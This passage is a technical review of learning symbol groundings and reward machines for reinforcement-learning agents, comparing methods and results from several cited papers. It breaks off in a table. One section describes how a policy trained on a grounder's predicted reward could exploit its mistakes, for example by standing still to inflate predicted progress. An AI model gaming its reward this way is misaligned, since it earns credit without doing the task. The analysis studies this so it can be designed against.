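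Pannacci and colleagues also filter the failures. Their program keeps every episode with a nonzero reward, but keeps a zero-reward episode only if the grounder's symbols wrongly led to "completed" or "violated". They present this as a way to use data efficiently, but it should also work against collapse. A grounder that always outputs "empty" predicts the ordinary failures correctly, so the program does not store them, and the new training data consists of the episodes that this grounder gets wrong.

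### Who recognises the symbols in order to pay the reward

To give graded rewards for the any-order task, a program must detect the first visit to each target, so something in the environment must already recognise the pickaxe, the lava and the door. In the experiments, the simulator does this by running the true symbols through a Moore machine and giving the value of the current state as the reward. With semi-supervised grounding, the agent doesn't need the hand-made labelling function that Krug and Neider object to, but in these experiments the reward is still computed with that function.

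The objection is strongest for simulators and for laboratories with a sensor at every station. A program that can detect when the agent is at the door can label the image "door". Ordinary supervised training on such labels would be faster and could not swap two symbols' names. The grid-world experiments are therefore best read as tests of the method, not as examples of where to use it.

Learning from rewards makes more sense when the source of the rewards does not provide labels. A commercial game may return only a score, and a person may be willing to judge results but not to label camera frames. Pannacci and colleagues give the example of an office robot that has to fetch the mail and a coffee, in that order, and bring them to someone's desk. The person at the desk can easily report whether both arrived. Penalties can also come from simple hardware, such as a bumper switch that detects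 a collision without identifying what the robot hit.

In these cases, though, the natural reward is sparse. The person at the desk sees the delivery but not the robot's stop at the mail room, and rewarding that stop would take another observer or sensor. So rewards that train a grounder well often come from a source that could have supplied labels instead. The method is most convincing when somebody can see that the robot has made progress but cannot easily record which symbol was true at each moment.

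*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* instead trains agents directly from the task specification, using a limited amount of data to ground the symbols. It needs no manually designed reward function or other outside source of reward, so the agent depends entirely on that grounding to determine whether it has succeeded.

### The environment's reward and the predicted reward

In the loop above, the policy trains on the reward that the environment returns, and the reward that the matrices predict trains only the grounder. The policy could train on the predicted reward too. The loop already computes it at every step, and it could provide graded rewards in an environment that rewards only completion. Umili and colleagues mention this use for a machine whose parts, including the grounder, are all known. If the grounder is still learning, the policy could earn predicted reward by exploiting the grounder's mistakes.

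One such exploit is to stand still. Suppose that on some empty cell the grounder gives "empty" a probability of 0.85 and each of the three targets 0.05, which is a fairly good prediction. If the agent stays there for 30 steps, the matrices treat each step as an independent observation, and the belief that the task is complete climbs to 0.48. The environment would give no reward for this. A policy trained on the predicted reward would learn to stand still, and without the environment's own reward, there would be no error signal to correct the grounder.

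Taking only the most probable symbol at each step removes this exploit, since the cell then counts as "empty" every time. It does not help when the grounder confidently mistakes an empty corner for the door. A safer design would use predicted progress only as a shaping bonus and subtract the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the bonuses then sum to the same constant for every episode, so a wrong grounder could slow learning but not change which policy is best. Pannacci and colleagues list shaping based on task progress as future work, for the early phase when neither the policy nor the grounder produces sensible behaviour.

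### The 2024 experiments

Umili and colleagues tested the loop in both versions of the grid world, one with coordinates as observations and the other with 64 by 64 images. They used the eight formulas listed in the previous section, four without forbidden symbols and four with one or two. They ran each method five times per task, with different random seeds, for 10,000 episodes. Rewards were graded and scaled so that the best possible total was 100.

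They compared three agents that use the same A2C algorithm but start with different knowledge:

| Agent | Rewards | Task automaton | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | yes | no | no |
| Neural reward machine | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary reward machine | yes | yes | yes |

The neural reward machine performed between the recurrent network and the ordinary reward machine, usually much closer to the ordinary reward machine. With coordinates as input, it almost matched the ordinary reward machine. The recurrent network generally did much worse, and on the tasks with forbidden symbols it often settled early on a mediocre policy. On these tasks, then, the agent gained a lot from knowing the automaton and lost little by not having the labels.

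The experiments do not establish that the grounder learned the right symbols, because the paper reports training rewards but not the grounder's accuracy. Several of the eight tasks treat two or three symbols alike, so a grounder could easily have swapped the names of two targets in a run with a perfect reward curve. Measuring accuracy would have revealed such errors, and it would have been easy because the simulator needs the true symbol at every step to compute the reward.

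The items also stay in the same cells, so each cell always produces the same observation. Pannacci and colleagues point out that a fixed layout makes grounding as trivial as recognising one image per symbol. The grounder could pass this test by memorising which corner the door is in, without learning what a door looks like. This is probably why images were hardly more difficult than coordinates.

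The comparison leaves out a simpler baseline, an agent with no grounder that receives the running total of its rewards as an extra input. Graded rewards reveal part of the automaton state directly. In F(a ∧ F b), the three states have three different values, so the total always identifies the state. The same holds for the two tasks that add forbidden symbols to this sequence. In the any-order tasks, the total gives the number of visits left but not which ones. This baseline would have shown how much of the gain comes from grounding. The total is no help once the environment stops giving rewards, for example after training. A grounder would be most useful then, but the experiments did not test that situation.

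### The 2026 experiments with sparse rewards

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco repeated the experiments with ten seeds per configuration and added a sparse reward scheme, which gives a positive reward on completion, a negative one when the task has become impossible, and zero otherwise. They scaled the total rewards so that the maximum is 100 in every task and the minimum is 0 in tasks without forbidden symbols and −100 in tasks with them.

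With graded rewards, the results followed the same pattern as in 2024. The ordinary reward machine always reached the maximum, and the neural reward machine came close to it, especially with coordinates. The recurrent network stayed below both.

With sparse rewards, all three agents did worse. On the tasks without forbidden symbols, even the ordinary reward machine levelled off at about 70 to 80 and then began to lose what it had learned. The neural reward machine and the recurrent network levelled off lower, with the neural reward machine slightly ahead. The researchers attribute this to the grounder receiving too little feedback to connect the symbols to the observations. Their explanation fits the collapse argument above, but it remains an inference without a measurement of the grounder. Exploration is also part of the problem, since the ordinary reward machine struggled even with perfect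 labels.

On the tasks with forbidden symbols, the ordinary and the neural reward machine both ended with a total reward of about 0. They had learned to avoid the forbidden cells but not to reach the targets. With images, the neural version did better than the ordinary one, which had the true labels. The researchers count this as a setting where their method performs comparably to a reward machine. They suggest that the grounder had probably identified the forbidden symbols, which are easier to ground because the penalty is immediate.

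This is weak evidence for grounding. An agent that never moves also scores 0, and in a fixed layout a policy can learn to avoid one or two cells from the penalties alone, without the automaton. The agents tied because neither completed the task, so the tie doesn't show whether the grounder could recognise the targets. The sparse experiments do show that true labels are not enough when success is this rare. An agent that seldom completes the task by chance needs better exploration or easier tasks to start with, whatever its grounder has learned.

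## Using many tasks to pin the symbols down

A single task can leave symbols ambiguous no matter how thoroughly the agent explores. A reward that comes only at the end also gives the grounder little to learn from, even when the task is unambiguous. Training one grounder on many tasks that share the same symbols helps with both problems, because one set of meanings must then fit the rewards of every task.

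### Intersecting the tasks

Suppose K tasks over the same symbols have reward machines M₁ to M_K. A mapping α of the symbols remains possible only if Mₖ(α(x)) = Mₖ(x) for every task k and every trace x. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for classifiers that reason over learned concepts. Training on the average of several tasks' losses has the same perfect solutions as training on one task whose rule is the conjunction of all the rules. The correct grounder minimises every task's loss, so a mapping that fails any task has a higher average loss.

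The surviving mappings are therefore the ones that appear on every task's list. For the three grid-world tasks counted by hand earlier, the lists are:

| True symbol | Any order | Fixed order | Any order, never the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe, lava, door | the same three, in any arrangement | each unchanged | the same three, in any arrangement |
| gem | gem or empty | gem or empty | gem |
| empty | gem or empty | gem or empty | empty |
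| **Mappings that work** | **24** | **4** | **6** |

The any-order task allows 24 mappings. Adding the fixed-order task rules out five of the six arrangements of the targets, which leaves 4 mappings. These differ only in how they map "gem" and "empty", and adding the task that forbids the gem rules out all but the identity.

How the tasks differ matters more than how many there are. In this example, adding the any-order task to the fixed-order task rules out no mappings, because the 4 that fit the fixed order are all among the 24 that fit any order. Pairing the any-order task with the version that forbids the gem leaves 6 mappings, 5 of them wrong. Two weak tasks can do much better. "Pickaxe, then lava" allows 27 mappings, because each of the other three symbols can take any of those three names, and "door, then gem" also allows 27. Together they allow only the identity mapping, because each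 task fixes two of the four named symbols and the pair prevents "empty" from taking any of their names.

Marconato and colleagues make a similar point about handwritten digits in their later introduction to reasoning shortcuts. A classifier learns that the images of 4 and 5 add up to 9 and that the images of 3 and 2 add up to 5. There are 10 × 6 = 60 ways to read the four digits that give both sums. If the classifier must also say whether the first digit in each pair is larger, 15 readings remain. If it must give the product as well as the sum, 4 remain, which is why they recommend the product. The three wrong readings among those 4 swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both, and adding the comparison rules them out.

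The 2023 paper tested the combination of sums and products on three ways of joining a neural network to logical rules. The training data contained only three pairs of digits. The scores are F1 for recognising the digits, a measure that runs from 0 to 100%:

| Training task | Probabilistic logic | Logic as a probabilistic penalty | Logic as a fuzzy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
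| Product | 38% | 76% | 78% |
| Both | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

The classifiers trained only on products got 98% to 100% of the products right, so their accuracy on products did not reveal that they were misreading the digits.

### One grounder and 10,000 formulas

Pannacci and colleagues use many tasks to train an agent that can follow formulas it has never seen. Each episode starts with a formula and ends at the first nonzero reward, which is 1 for satisfying the formula or −1 for making it impossible to satisfy. They deliberately give no reward for partial progress, so this is the sparse setting where the single-task grounder struggled.

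The agent consists of four neural networks: the grounder, an image encoder, a formula encoder and a network that chooses actions. At each step:

1. The grounder's most probable symbol reduces the formula to what remains to be done, a rewriting called *progression*.
2. The two encoders turn the image and the remaining formula into vectors.
3. The action network reads both vectors and picks an action.

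Suppose the agent must reach the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, without touching lava. Entering an empty cell leaves the formula unchanged. Reaching the egg reduces it to "pickaxe, then door, without touching lava". Touching lava turns it into "false", because the agent can no longer complete the task.

The belief over automaton states from the earlier method would be a poor input here. Each formula has its own automaton, so the third number in the belief would mean something different in every task, whereas a remaining formula always means the same thing. The disadvantage is that progression needs one definite symbol, so the error in the agent's actions cannot pass back through it to the grounder.

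The grounder therefore learns separately, from recorded episodes. For each one, the program loads the automaton for that episode's formula into the matrix layer and trains the grounder as in the single-task method. The matrices change from episode to episode, but all formulas share the grounder's weights.

Pannacci and colleagues found it too slow to compile automata during training, so they fixed a set of 10,000 formulas and compiled them in advance. In the grid world, the largest of these combine four sequences of five targets each, and keeping track of all four takes up to 6⁴ = 1,296 states. After training, the agent needs only progression, which works on the formula itself, so it is practical to test on much larger formulas. One test combines twelve sequences, which by the same calculation would take up to 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, states.

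The grounder trains only on the episodes that pass the filter described in the previous section. These are the episodes with a nonzero reward and the zero-reward episodes in which progression wrongly reached "true" or "false".

### Why many tasks help with sparse rewards

Some of the training formulas are very short. If the whole task is "eventually door", a reward of 1 means that the last image shows a door and none of the earlier ones did. In the grid world, each formula has one to four sequences of one to five targets, and each target has a 25% chance of being a choice between two symbols. If both numbers are drawn uniformly, about 375 of the 10,000 formulas name a single symbol. An agent that moves at random will often complete these, and once the grounder has learned a few symbols from them, the longer formulas become easier to interpret.

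The generator treats all symbols alike, but this does not bring back the any-order problem on a larger scale, because the program has the formula that applied to each episode. Swapping "door" and "egg" would leave the set of formulas about the same overall, but the program would then predict the wrong reward when the agent reaches a door under the formula "eventually door".

The experiments do not show how many tasks the grounder needs, because Pannacci and colleagues did not vary the number of formulas or train on a single formula in the same environments. Their setup also differs from the earlier single-task experiments in grid size, layouts and learning algorithm, so the improvement can't be credited to the number of tasks alone. By the counting argument, a handful of well-chosen formulas would remove every shortcut. The thousands of others probably matter mainly for teaching the agent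 to follow new formulas.

This matters outside a simulator because something has to judge every task. Stopping each of 10,000 tasks at the exact step where it succeeds or fails would require a program that already recognises the symbols. A grounder that needed only three or four tasks would be much more useful.

### Teaching the formula encoder first

The formula encoder is a graph neural network that passes information along the edges of the formula's syntax tree, which has a node for each symbol and operator. Pannacci and colleagues took this design from LTL2Action, a 2021 method by Vaezipoor and colleagues that assumes a known labelling function. They also adopted its pretraining environment, where every action outputs a symbol, so the encoder can learn what a formula requires without having to recognise or reach anything.

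Pannacci and colleagues pretrained the encoder for 10 million steps, then froze it and trained the rest of the agent. They compared this with an encoder that kept learning after pretraining and with one that had no pretraining. Both pretrained versions learned faster in the grid world, and the frozen one did best. Without pretraining, some runs on tasks with a forbidden symbol had not converged after 20 million steps. They suggest that when the encoder keeps learning, errors sent back from the other, untrained networks partly undo the pretraining.

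They also say that a frozen encoder makes learning more stable while the grounder is still unreliable. This is plausible, but their comparison used true labels, so it does not test that explanation.

### A network built from the formula

The main competitor is the older modular network mentioned at the start, which learns no explicit symbols. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, train a small recurrent network for each operator and each symbol, and connect these modules in the shape of the formula's syntax tree. The network for "eventually gem, and always factory" has five modules: "and" at the root, "eventually" and "always" below it, and "gem" and "factory" at the bottom. At every step, each module receives features of the agent's surroundings and its parent's previous state, updates its own state, and passes that state up to its parent. The root's state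 determines the action probabilities.

Every formula that mentions a gem uses the same "gem" module, and every formula that contains "eventually" uses the same "eventually" module. Kuo and colleagues argue that this sharing forces each module to learn what its symbol or operator means. This is essentially the intersection argument with more unknowns, because the modular network must learn "eventually" and "gem" together from the rewards. The matrix layer has the rules of temporal logic built in, so it only needs to learn the symbols.

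Kuo and colleagues tested the idea in two domains. In the first, the agent outputs symbols directly, so there is nothing to ground. In the second, a robot moves around a small Minecraft-like map. The table gives the share of formulas that each network executed without any error:

| Formulas | Symbols: modules | Symbols: formula as one vector | Map: modules | Map: formula as one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
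| Seen in training | 97% | 65% | 73% | 54% |
| New, same length | 90% | 74% | 67% | 59% |
| New, 10–15 elements | 60% | 39% | 52% | 36% |
| New, 15–20 elements | 39% | 23% | 57% | 31% |

The modular structure clearly helped, but generalisation also depended on the number of training formulas. In the symbol domain, accuracy on new formulas rose from 65% after training on 1,000 formulas to 90% after training on 10,000.

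The map experiment is weaker evidence that a network can learn without a labelling function, because the robot also received its distance to the goal as input. A distance of zero to the gem means the robot is at the gem, so this input already supplied part of the grounding.

Without explicit symbols, there is no grounder accuracy to measure, and another program, such as a planner or a safety monitor, cannot use what the network has learned about doors. Kuo and colleagues note that their agent does not identify what went wrong after a failure, and they leave open how to direct the correction to the module at fault. In a neural reward machine, the backward pass through the automaton does this for individual images, though imperfectly. Umili and colleagues say that the modular approach helps only when there are many tasks and cannot speed up learning on one.

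Pannacci and colleagues call this the only earlier method for learning to follow many formulas without a known grounding. A preprint by Xu and Fekri (2024), *Grounding Subgoals of Temporal Logic Tasks in Online Reinforcement Learning*, comes close. Its agent learns explicit labels from a single task and reuses them on new ones. The agent compares successful with failed episodes to find *key states*, such as the square where a lever lies. An integer program then assigns the task's symbols to the key states so that every successful sequence reaches the accepting state.

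The integer program has the same ambiguity as any single-task method. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must fetch a lever and a gear in either order and then a wheel. Swapping "lever" and "gear" satisfies every constraint, and nothing in the program favors the correct assignment. If a later task required the lever before the gear, the robot could then go to the gear first. A second training task that fixed the order would prevent this.

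### Results on new formulas

Pannacci and colleagues tested their agent in a 7 × 7 grid world and in FlatWorld, the plane with coloured zones. *Partially ordered* tasks consist of one or more sequences of targets that the agent can work on in parallel. *Avoidance* tasks add one symbol that the agent must not touch until it has finished. After training, the researchers tested the agent on new formulas with longer sequences or more sequences. In the grid world, partially ordered tasks increased from at most five targets per sequence in training to 15 in testing, and from at most four sequences to 12. The changes in FlatWorld were small, from at most three targets to four and from one sequence to two.

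The scores below are average total rewards over five random seeds with 1,000 episodes each. A score of 1 means the agent completed every task.

| Tasks | Formulas | Learned grounder | Kuo and colleagues | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, partially ordered | training size | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| | longer | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| | more sequences | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid, avoidance | training size | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
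| | longer | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| | more sequences | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
| FlatWorld, partially ordered | training size | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| | longer | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| | more sequences | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | training size | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| | longer | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| | more sequences | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

In the grid world, agents that learned the symbols from rewards performed almost as well as agents given the true labels. The learned grounder even scored slightly higher on longer avoidance tasks, which is probably chance. It converged within 1 million steps, or 5% of the training run, so the agent was in effect training with correct labels for the other 95%. This explains why the two columns are so close.

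The modular network did fairly well on the partially ordered tasks but took much longer to finish them. Judging by the discounted rewards, which shrink by 6% per step, its successful episodes at training size lasted about 28 steps, compared with about 12 for the other two agents. It learned almost nothing on avoidance tasks. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Kuo and colleagues gave small rewards for each valid step and started with shorter formulas, whereas the new experiments gave rewards only at the end and apparently did not start with shorter formulas.

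In FlatWorld, the grounder's accuracy on the partially ordered tasks was above 95% but below 100%, because it is hard to tell from the image whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone. This had little effect on most tests, but with two sequences the score fell to 0.930, compared with 0.983 with true labels. Progression makes such errors permanent. If the grounder labels a point just outside the red zone as red, progression deletes "red" from the remaining formula, and the agent no longer has a reason to go there. Keeping a belief would let later evidence correct the error.

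All three agents failed the FlatWorld avoidance tasks, including the agent with true labels, although these tasks had only one or two targets in training. An agent can score near zero without standing still. The learned-grounder agent's average reward was −0.008 before discounting and −0.059 after, which is possible only if it had late successes and earlier violations. It must have succeeded in at least 5% of the episodes and touched the forbidden zone in about as many or more.

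The grounder nevertheless exceeded 95% accuracy on these tasks. It can learn from a poor policy as long as episodes end in informative rewards, and an agent that repeatedly enters forbidden zones produces many such episodes. Better grounding would therefore not fix the failure, which lies in learning to act. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) describes limited handling of safety constraints as a general weakness of existing methods for following temporal logic formulas.

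The 95% figure is an average, so it can hide a badly recognised rare symbol. The near-perfect scores on partially ordered tasks are better evidence here that every symbol is right. Each symbol appears in thousands of formulas in different roles, so an agent with two symbols swapped would fail many of them.

### How much random layouts prove

The fixed layout of the 2024 grid world let a grounder succeed by memorising one image per symbol. To prevent this, Pannacci and colleagues place the items at random in every episode. Their grid has 49 cells, and each of the five items occupies two of them, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁴ arrangements, too many for a grounder to memorise.

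Random layouts also remove a kind of ambiguity that extra tasks alone might not. With fixed items, a grounder can give every cell its own label, which is why the any-order task allowed millions of labellings. When the items move, a cell's position no longer determines what it contains, so the grounder has to label the cell by its contents.

However, the new grid world is visually simple. Each image is centred on the agent, so the cell that matters is always the middle 8 × 8 pixels, and every door has the same icon. Once the grounder has learned to ignore the other 48 cells, it only needs to recognise one small picture per symbol, plus the empty cell. Learning to ignore those cells from rewards alone is an achievement, but much easier than recognising doors of different shapes in changing light.

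FlatWorld is slightly harder, because the agent can be anywhere in the image and the grounder has to relate its position to the zones. Even there, each symbol always has the same colour. Pannacci and colleagues list noisy observations and symbols that concern more than the agent's location as future work. The symbols could be the harder problem. If a task refers to "carrying the gem" and the image does not show what the agent is carrying, a grounder that looks at one image at a time cannot learn the symbol, however many tasks use it.

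## When the task automaton must be learned too

The methods so far give the agent a formula or an automaton for its task. Sometimes nobody can supply one, for example when the rewards come from a commercial game whose scoring rules are secret. The agent then has to learn the automaton along with the grounder. This is possible, but without a given formula or automaton, nothing ties the symbols to their names.

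### Making every part trainable

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* keeps the matrix equations of the neural reward machine but starts with no knowledge of the task. The transition matrices T and the reward matrix R are trainable parameters, and the grounder starts with random weights. As with a known automaton, training alternates between acting and fitting the recorded rewards, but the reward error now updates T, R and the grounder. Umili and colleagues listed this "pure learning" setting in 2024 as a possible use of their model but did not test it.

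The user has to choose the number of symbols and the number of automaton states in advance, but the agent can count the different reward values as it encounters them. With five symbols, five states and four reward values, T has 125 parameters and R has 20. With 30 states instead of five, T has 4,500 and R has 120.

The softmax temperature τ now matters, because training has to find the automaton. The experiments used τ = 0.5. At this temperature, a parameter that is larger by 1 than the other four in its row gets a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.40 at τ = 1. The lower temperature helps make the automaton discrete but doesn't guarantee it, because the rows become nearly one-hot only if training also drives the parameters far apart.

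The grounder gets very little training signal at the start. If all five transition matrices were identical, the automaton would move the same way for every symbol, so the reward error would have no gradient with respect to the grounder. Small random differences between the initial matrices provide a gradient. They also influence which of the five outputs ends up responding to the door, since the task itself favours none of them.

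### Results against a recurrent network

The researchers reused the grid world of the 2024 experiments, with coordinates or images as observations and the same eight formulas. They set the number of symbols to the true value, 5, and tried 5 and 30 automaton states. They trained the agent with A2C, using five random seeds per task. The baseline agent used a two-layer LSTM, a common recurrent network, for memory.

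The learned machine generally earned more reward than the LSTM, and the gap was largest on the four tasks with forbidden symbols. The researchers attribute this to the frequent, immediate penalties on those tasks. That is plausible, but the learned machine is also trained to predict rewards, and the paper does not describe a control in which the LSTM receives the same extra training. Some of the gain may therefore come from reward prediction and not from the automaton structure.

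The paper reports only training rewards. It does not compare the learned automata with the true ones or measure whether the grounder separated the right observations. One result suggests that these checks matter. The machines with 5 and 30 states earned almost the same rewards, yet two of the eight tasks need more than five states in a definite machine. Visiting three places in any order takes eight, and F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c takes six. A good policy on these tasks therefore doesn't imply a correct automaton.

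An agent can manage with fewer states if it always follows one route. Hyde and Santos (2024) saw this in an office grid world in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. Their method also learns a reward machine without given symbols, using an integer program to find the smallest machine that explains the observed rewards. In one task, a robot must bring coffee and mail to an office, which takes four states if it can collect them in either order. The learned machines averaged about 3.2 states over ten trials because the agent sometimes settled on a single order, and it still performed optimally. A five-state neural machine could be enough for the same reason. It could also be storing information in blended beliefs, since at τ = 0.5 its state need not be definite.

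### Why the names are arbitrary

Take any trained model and exchange two of the grounder's outputs, so that images of the pickaxe now produce "door" and images of the door produce "pickaxe". Then exchange the matrices T[pickaxe] and T[door] as well. The belief update is

bₜ = Σσ pₜ[σ] · (bₜ₋₁ T[σ]),

and the exchange only changes the order of the terms in this sum. Every belief and every predicted reward stays the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. The same is true of any renaming π that sets p′ₜ[π(σ)] = pₜ[σ] and T′[π(σ)] = T[σ]. Five symbols have 5! = 120 orderings, so each solution belongs to a family of 120 equally good ones, before any merging of symbols.

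When the automaton is known, a renaming of the symbols works only if it leaves the task unchanged. The pickaxe-then-door task, with the symbols pickaxe, door and empty, therefore allowed only the correct mapping. When the automaton is learned too, all six orderings of those symbols work. In one of them, the learned automaton requires "door, then pickaxe", the reverse of the real task, and the grounder compensates by labeling the pickaxe "door" and the door "pickaxe".

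Numbering the symbols is therefore more accurate than naming them. If someone attached the author's five names to the five outputs in a fixed order, even a perfect grounder would match only one symbol in five on average, because a random ordering leaves one item in its original place on average. The numbering of the automaton's states is also arbitrary, but this matters less because nobody expects state 3 to mean anything in advance.

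Training on more tasks can rule out wrong mappings when the formulas are known. But it doesn't help determine the symbols' names if the agent has to learn every task's automaton, because the same renaming can be applied to all the automata without changing any rewards.

### What "the right symbols" can still mean

The rewards can still determine which observations belong together. If the grounder gives two observations the same symbol, the machine predicts the same rewards whichever one the agent sees. The grouping is therefore correct only if swapping one observation for the other never changes an episode's rewards. In the any-order task, the gem and an empty cell pass this test, but the pickaxe and the door fail it, because visiting the pickaxe twice does not earn the same reward as visiting both.

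This gives a count to set beside the earlier one for known automata, under the same assumptions and with enough machine states.

| Task | Mappings that work, automaton known | Mappings that work, automaton learned | Groups that the rewards separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 24 | 240 | pickaxe / lava / door / gem and empty |
| Fixed order | 4 | 240 | pickaxe / lava / door / gem and empty |
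| Any order, never the gem | 6 | 120 | all five |

The 240 mappings consist of 120 one-to-one mappings and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 that merge "gem" with "empty". A fixed order determines the names of the three targets when the automaton is given, but it gives no advantage over the any-order task when the automaton is learned, because the learned automaton can represent that order under any assignment of the three names.

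In this setting, then, learning the right symbols means partitioning the observations correctly and giving each part a number. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea for classifiers that learn both their concepts and the rule that combines them. Under its definition, a model has the intended meanings if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and invertible relabelling, and the learned rule undoes those changes. The paper calls the learned concepts "anonymous" because a person has to find out afterwards which is which.

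Even the partition can go wrong when the data are incomplete. In the paper's example, a model has to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data include even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. The model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and learn the rule "first minus second". This rule is right for every training pair, but it gives −1, an invalid answer, for an even digit followed by an odd one. Given the true rule, the model could still have confused 2 with 4, but it would have answered even–odd pairs correctly.

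Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a joint reasoning shortcut, because the error can lie in the concepts, the rule or both. In their experiments, the usual remedies often failed when the rule was learned too. Marconato and colleagues likewise conclude that labelling some concepts and adding tasks help but do not remove every joint shortcut. An agent that always visits the pickaxe before the door collects data with the same kind of gap. It never sees the reward for the other order, so its automaton can be wrong about that order.

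The number of symbols also affects the partition. Three symbols are too few to separate the four groups of the any-order task, while with ten the grounder could spread the empty cells over several symbols without losing reward. The paper on the fully learnable method acknowledges that knowing the true number is unrealistic and lists tests of wrong estimates as future work.

### Recovering the machine from an expert's behaviour

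Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, check the recovered partition against the true one in a setting where the algorithm observes no rewards. Its inputs are a model of how actions change the environment's state, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and an expert's *history policy*, meaning the probability of each action given the current state and the states visited before it. The expert acts optimally for a hidden reward machine, apart from a built-in preference for some randomness.

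The inference uses differences in the expert's behaviour. In the earlier example, the agent is on the door cell, with the pickaxe to its left and the lava to its right. If the expert usually goes left after one history and right after another, the machine must be in different states after those two histories. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a satisfiability solver searches for transitions and a labelling of the cells that meet all the constraints.

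Shehab and colleagues tested this on 4 × 4 grids. In one task, a robot had to patrol four rooms in order. Using histories of up to nine steps, the solver found 36 solutions, all of which were the true machine and the true rooms under different names. The start state and the label of the first cell are fixed, which leaves 3! = 6 ways to name the other three states and six ways to name the other three rooms, or 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Fixing the first cell's label only gives its room a number, without identifying what kind of room it is. In a warehouse task, the algorithm separated the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, and put all other cells in one group.

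In general, the method is guaranteed only to find a machine that is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning that an optimal agent would behave identically under both after every history. This is weaker than recovering the true machine up to renaming, because the expert's actions provide no evidence of distinctions that never affect them.

The proof of this guarantee needs histories as long as the number of cells times the square of the bound on machine states, which is 256 steps for 16 cells and a bound of four. In practice, histories of nine steps were enough, but they still produced 414 million constraints, which took 25 gigabytes to store. Shehab and colleagues therefore added an active version, which looks for pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate machines are about evenly split, and queries the expert's behavior after each history. On the patrol task, this reduced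 constraint storage to 0.15 gigabytes and total running time from about two hours to one. With the larger of two sample sizes, 96.6% of 30 trials ended with only the 36 correct solutions.

This is much stronger evidence about the symbols than a reward curve, but the perceptual problem is much easier, because each cell is already a separate, numbered state and the solver never has to recognise anything. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a practical system, since it assumes exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. In related work, *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) learn both the machine and its key events from visual demonstrations, without predefined symbols.

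### Writing conditions instead of symbols

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines avoid the naming problem because their transitions use conditions such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6" instead of symbols. Whoever designed the observation decided what x means, so no renaming can change it.

Their learning algorithm starts with a one-state machine and compares its rewards with the real ones. After each mismatch, it stores the episode and uses a solver to find the smallest machine consistent with all the stored episodes. In one version, the user lists the conditions that the machine may use. In the other, the user supplies only a box template with an interval for each component of the observation, and the solver finds the intervals' boundaries.

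Both versions were tested in an office world of 15 by 11 units, where a robot has to visit certain places in order. With whole-number coordinates, the agents reached optimal performance. With continuous coordinates, they performed well but not optimally, and the learned boundaries for the first office on the route differed from the true ones by at most about 0.002. Some learned machines had a different number of states from the original but gave the same rewards on every trajectory that could occur. The theory guarantees only this equivalence in rewards, and only in the limit and if the template can express the true conditions.

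A person can check such a machine against a floor plan, so it is the more readable answer for the coordinate version of the grid world. The conditions can also cover more than position. In a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, one condition is that the car returns to the valley at near-zero velocity.

The approach requires observations that consist of a few quantities with known meanings, and regions simple enough to describe with inequalities. Images meet neither requirement. Even coordinates are a problem if the layout changes every episode, because "x between 5 and 6" stops meaning "at the door" once the door has moved. The observation would then have to include the door's position, which someone would have to detect.

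### When to give up the intended meanings

Learning the automaton makes sense when nobody knows the task's structure and only the policy matters. The agent needs a memory, and a small automaton is easier to inspect than an LSTM's hidden vector, but only after someone has looked at the images assigned to each numbered symbol. Learning the automaton also makes sense as a way to discover a task, if a person is willing to interpret the result.

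Learning the automaton is a poor choice when the author can write the formula, which takes one line and can reduce 240 possible mappings to four. An agent with anonymous symbols also cannot follow a new instruction such as "never touch the lava", because it cannot tell which of its symbols the instruction refers to. A safety monitor that reads the symbols has the same problem.

If a task is easy to describe in words but hard to write as a formula, a language model may be able to write the machine. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) does this, then uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to decide which symbols are true in each image. The symbols keep their human names throughout because both models work from the same words. The labels contain errors, so the method tracks the probability of being in each machine state, using error rates estimated from some trajectories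 with true labels. In three simulated domains, it completed more tasks than earlier methods that used vision-language models for rewards. For ordinary objects such as doors and gems, this is probably a better starting point than learning everything from rewards. A fully learned machine is more useful when the relevant events have no common names or look unlike anything a pretrained model has seen.

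## Testing the learned symbols and repairing wrong ones

### When wrong symbols do harm

Swapped symbol names do harm only when somebody reuses the grounder for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues discuss reusing it for new tasks, explanations and formal checks.

Suppose an agent has learned the any-order task (visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door), whose rewards allow six namings of the three targets. The author now tells it to reach the door without touching the lava (¬lava U door) and provides no rewards for this. An agent that follows the new instruction competently behaves as follows:

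| Namings | Cell that the grounder labels "door" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the door | reaches the door and avoids the lava, as intended |
| 1 | the door | reaches the door but avoids the pickaxe, and may cross the lava |
| 2 | the pickaxe | goes to the pickaxe |
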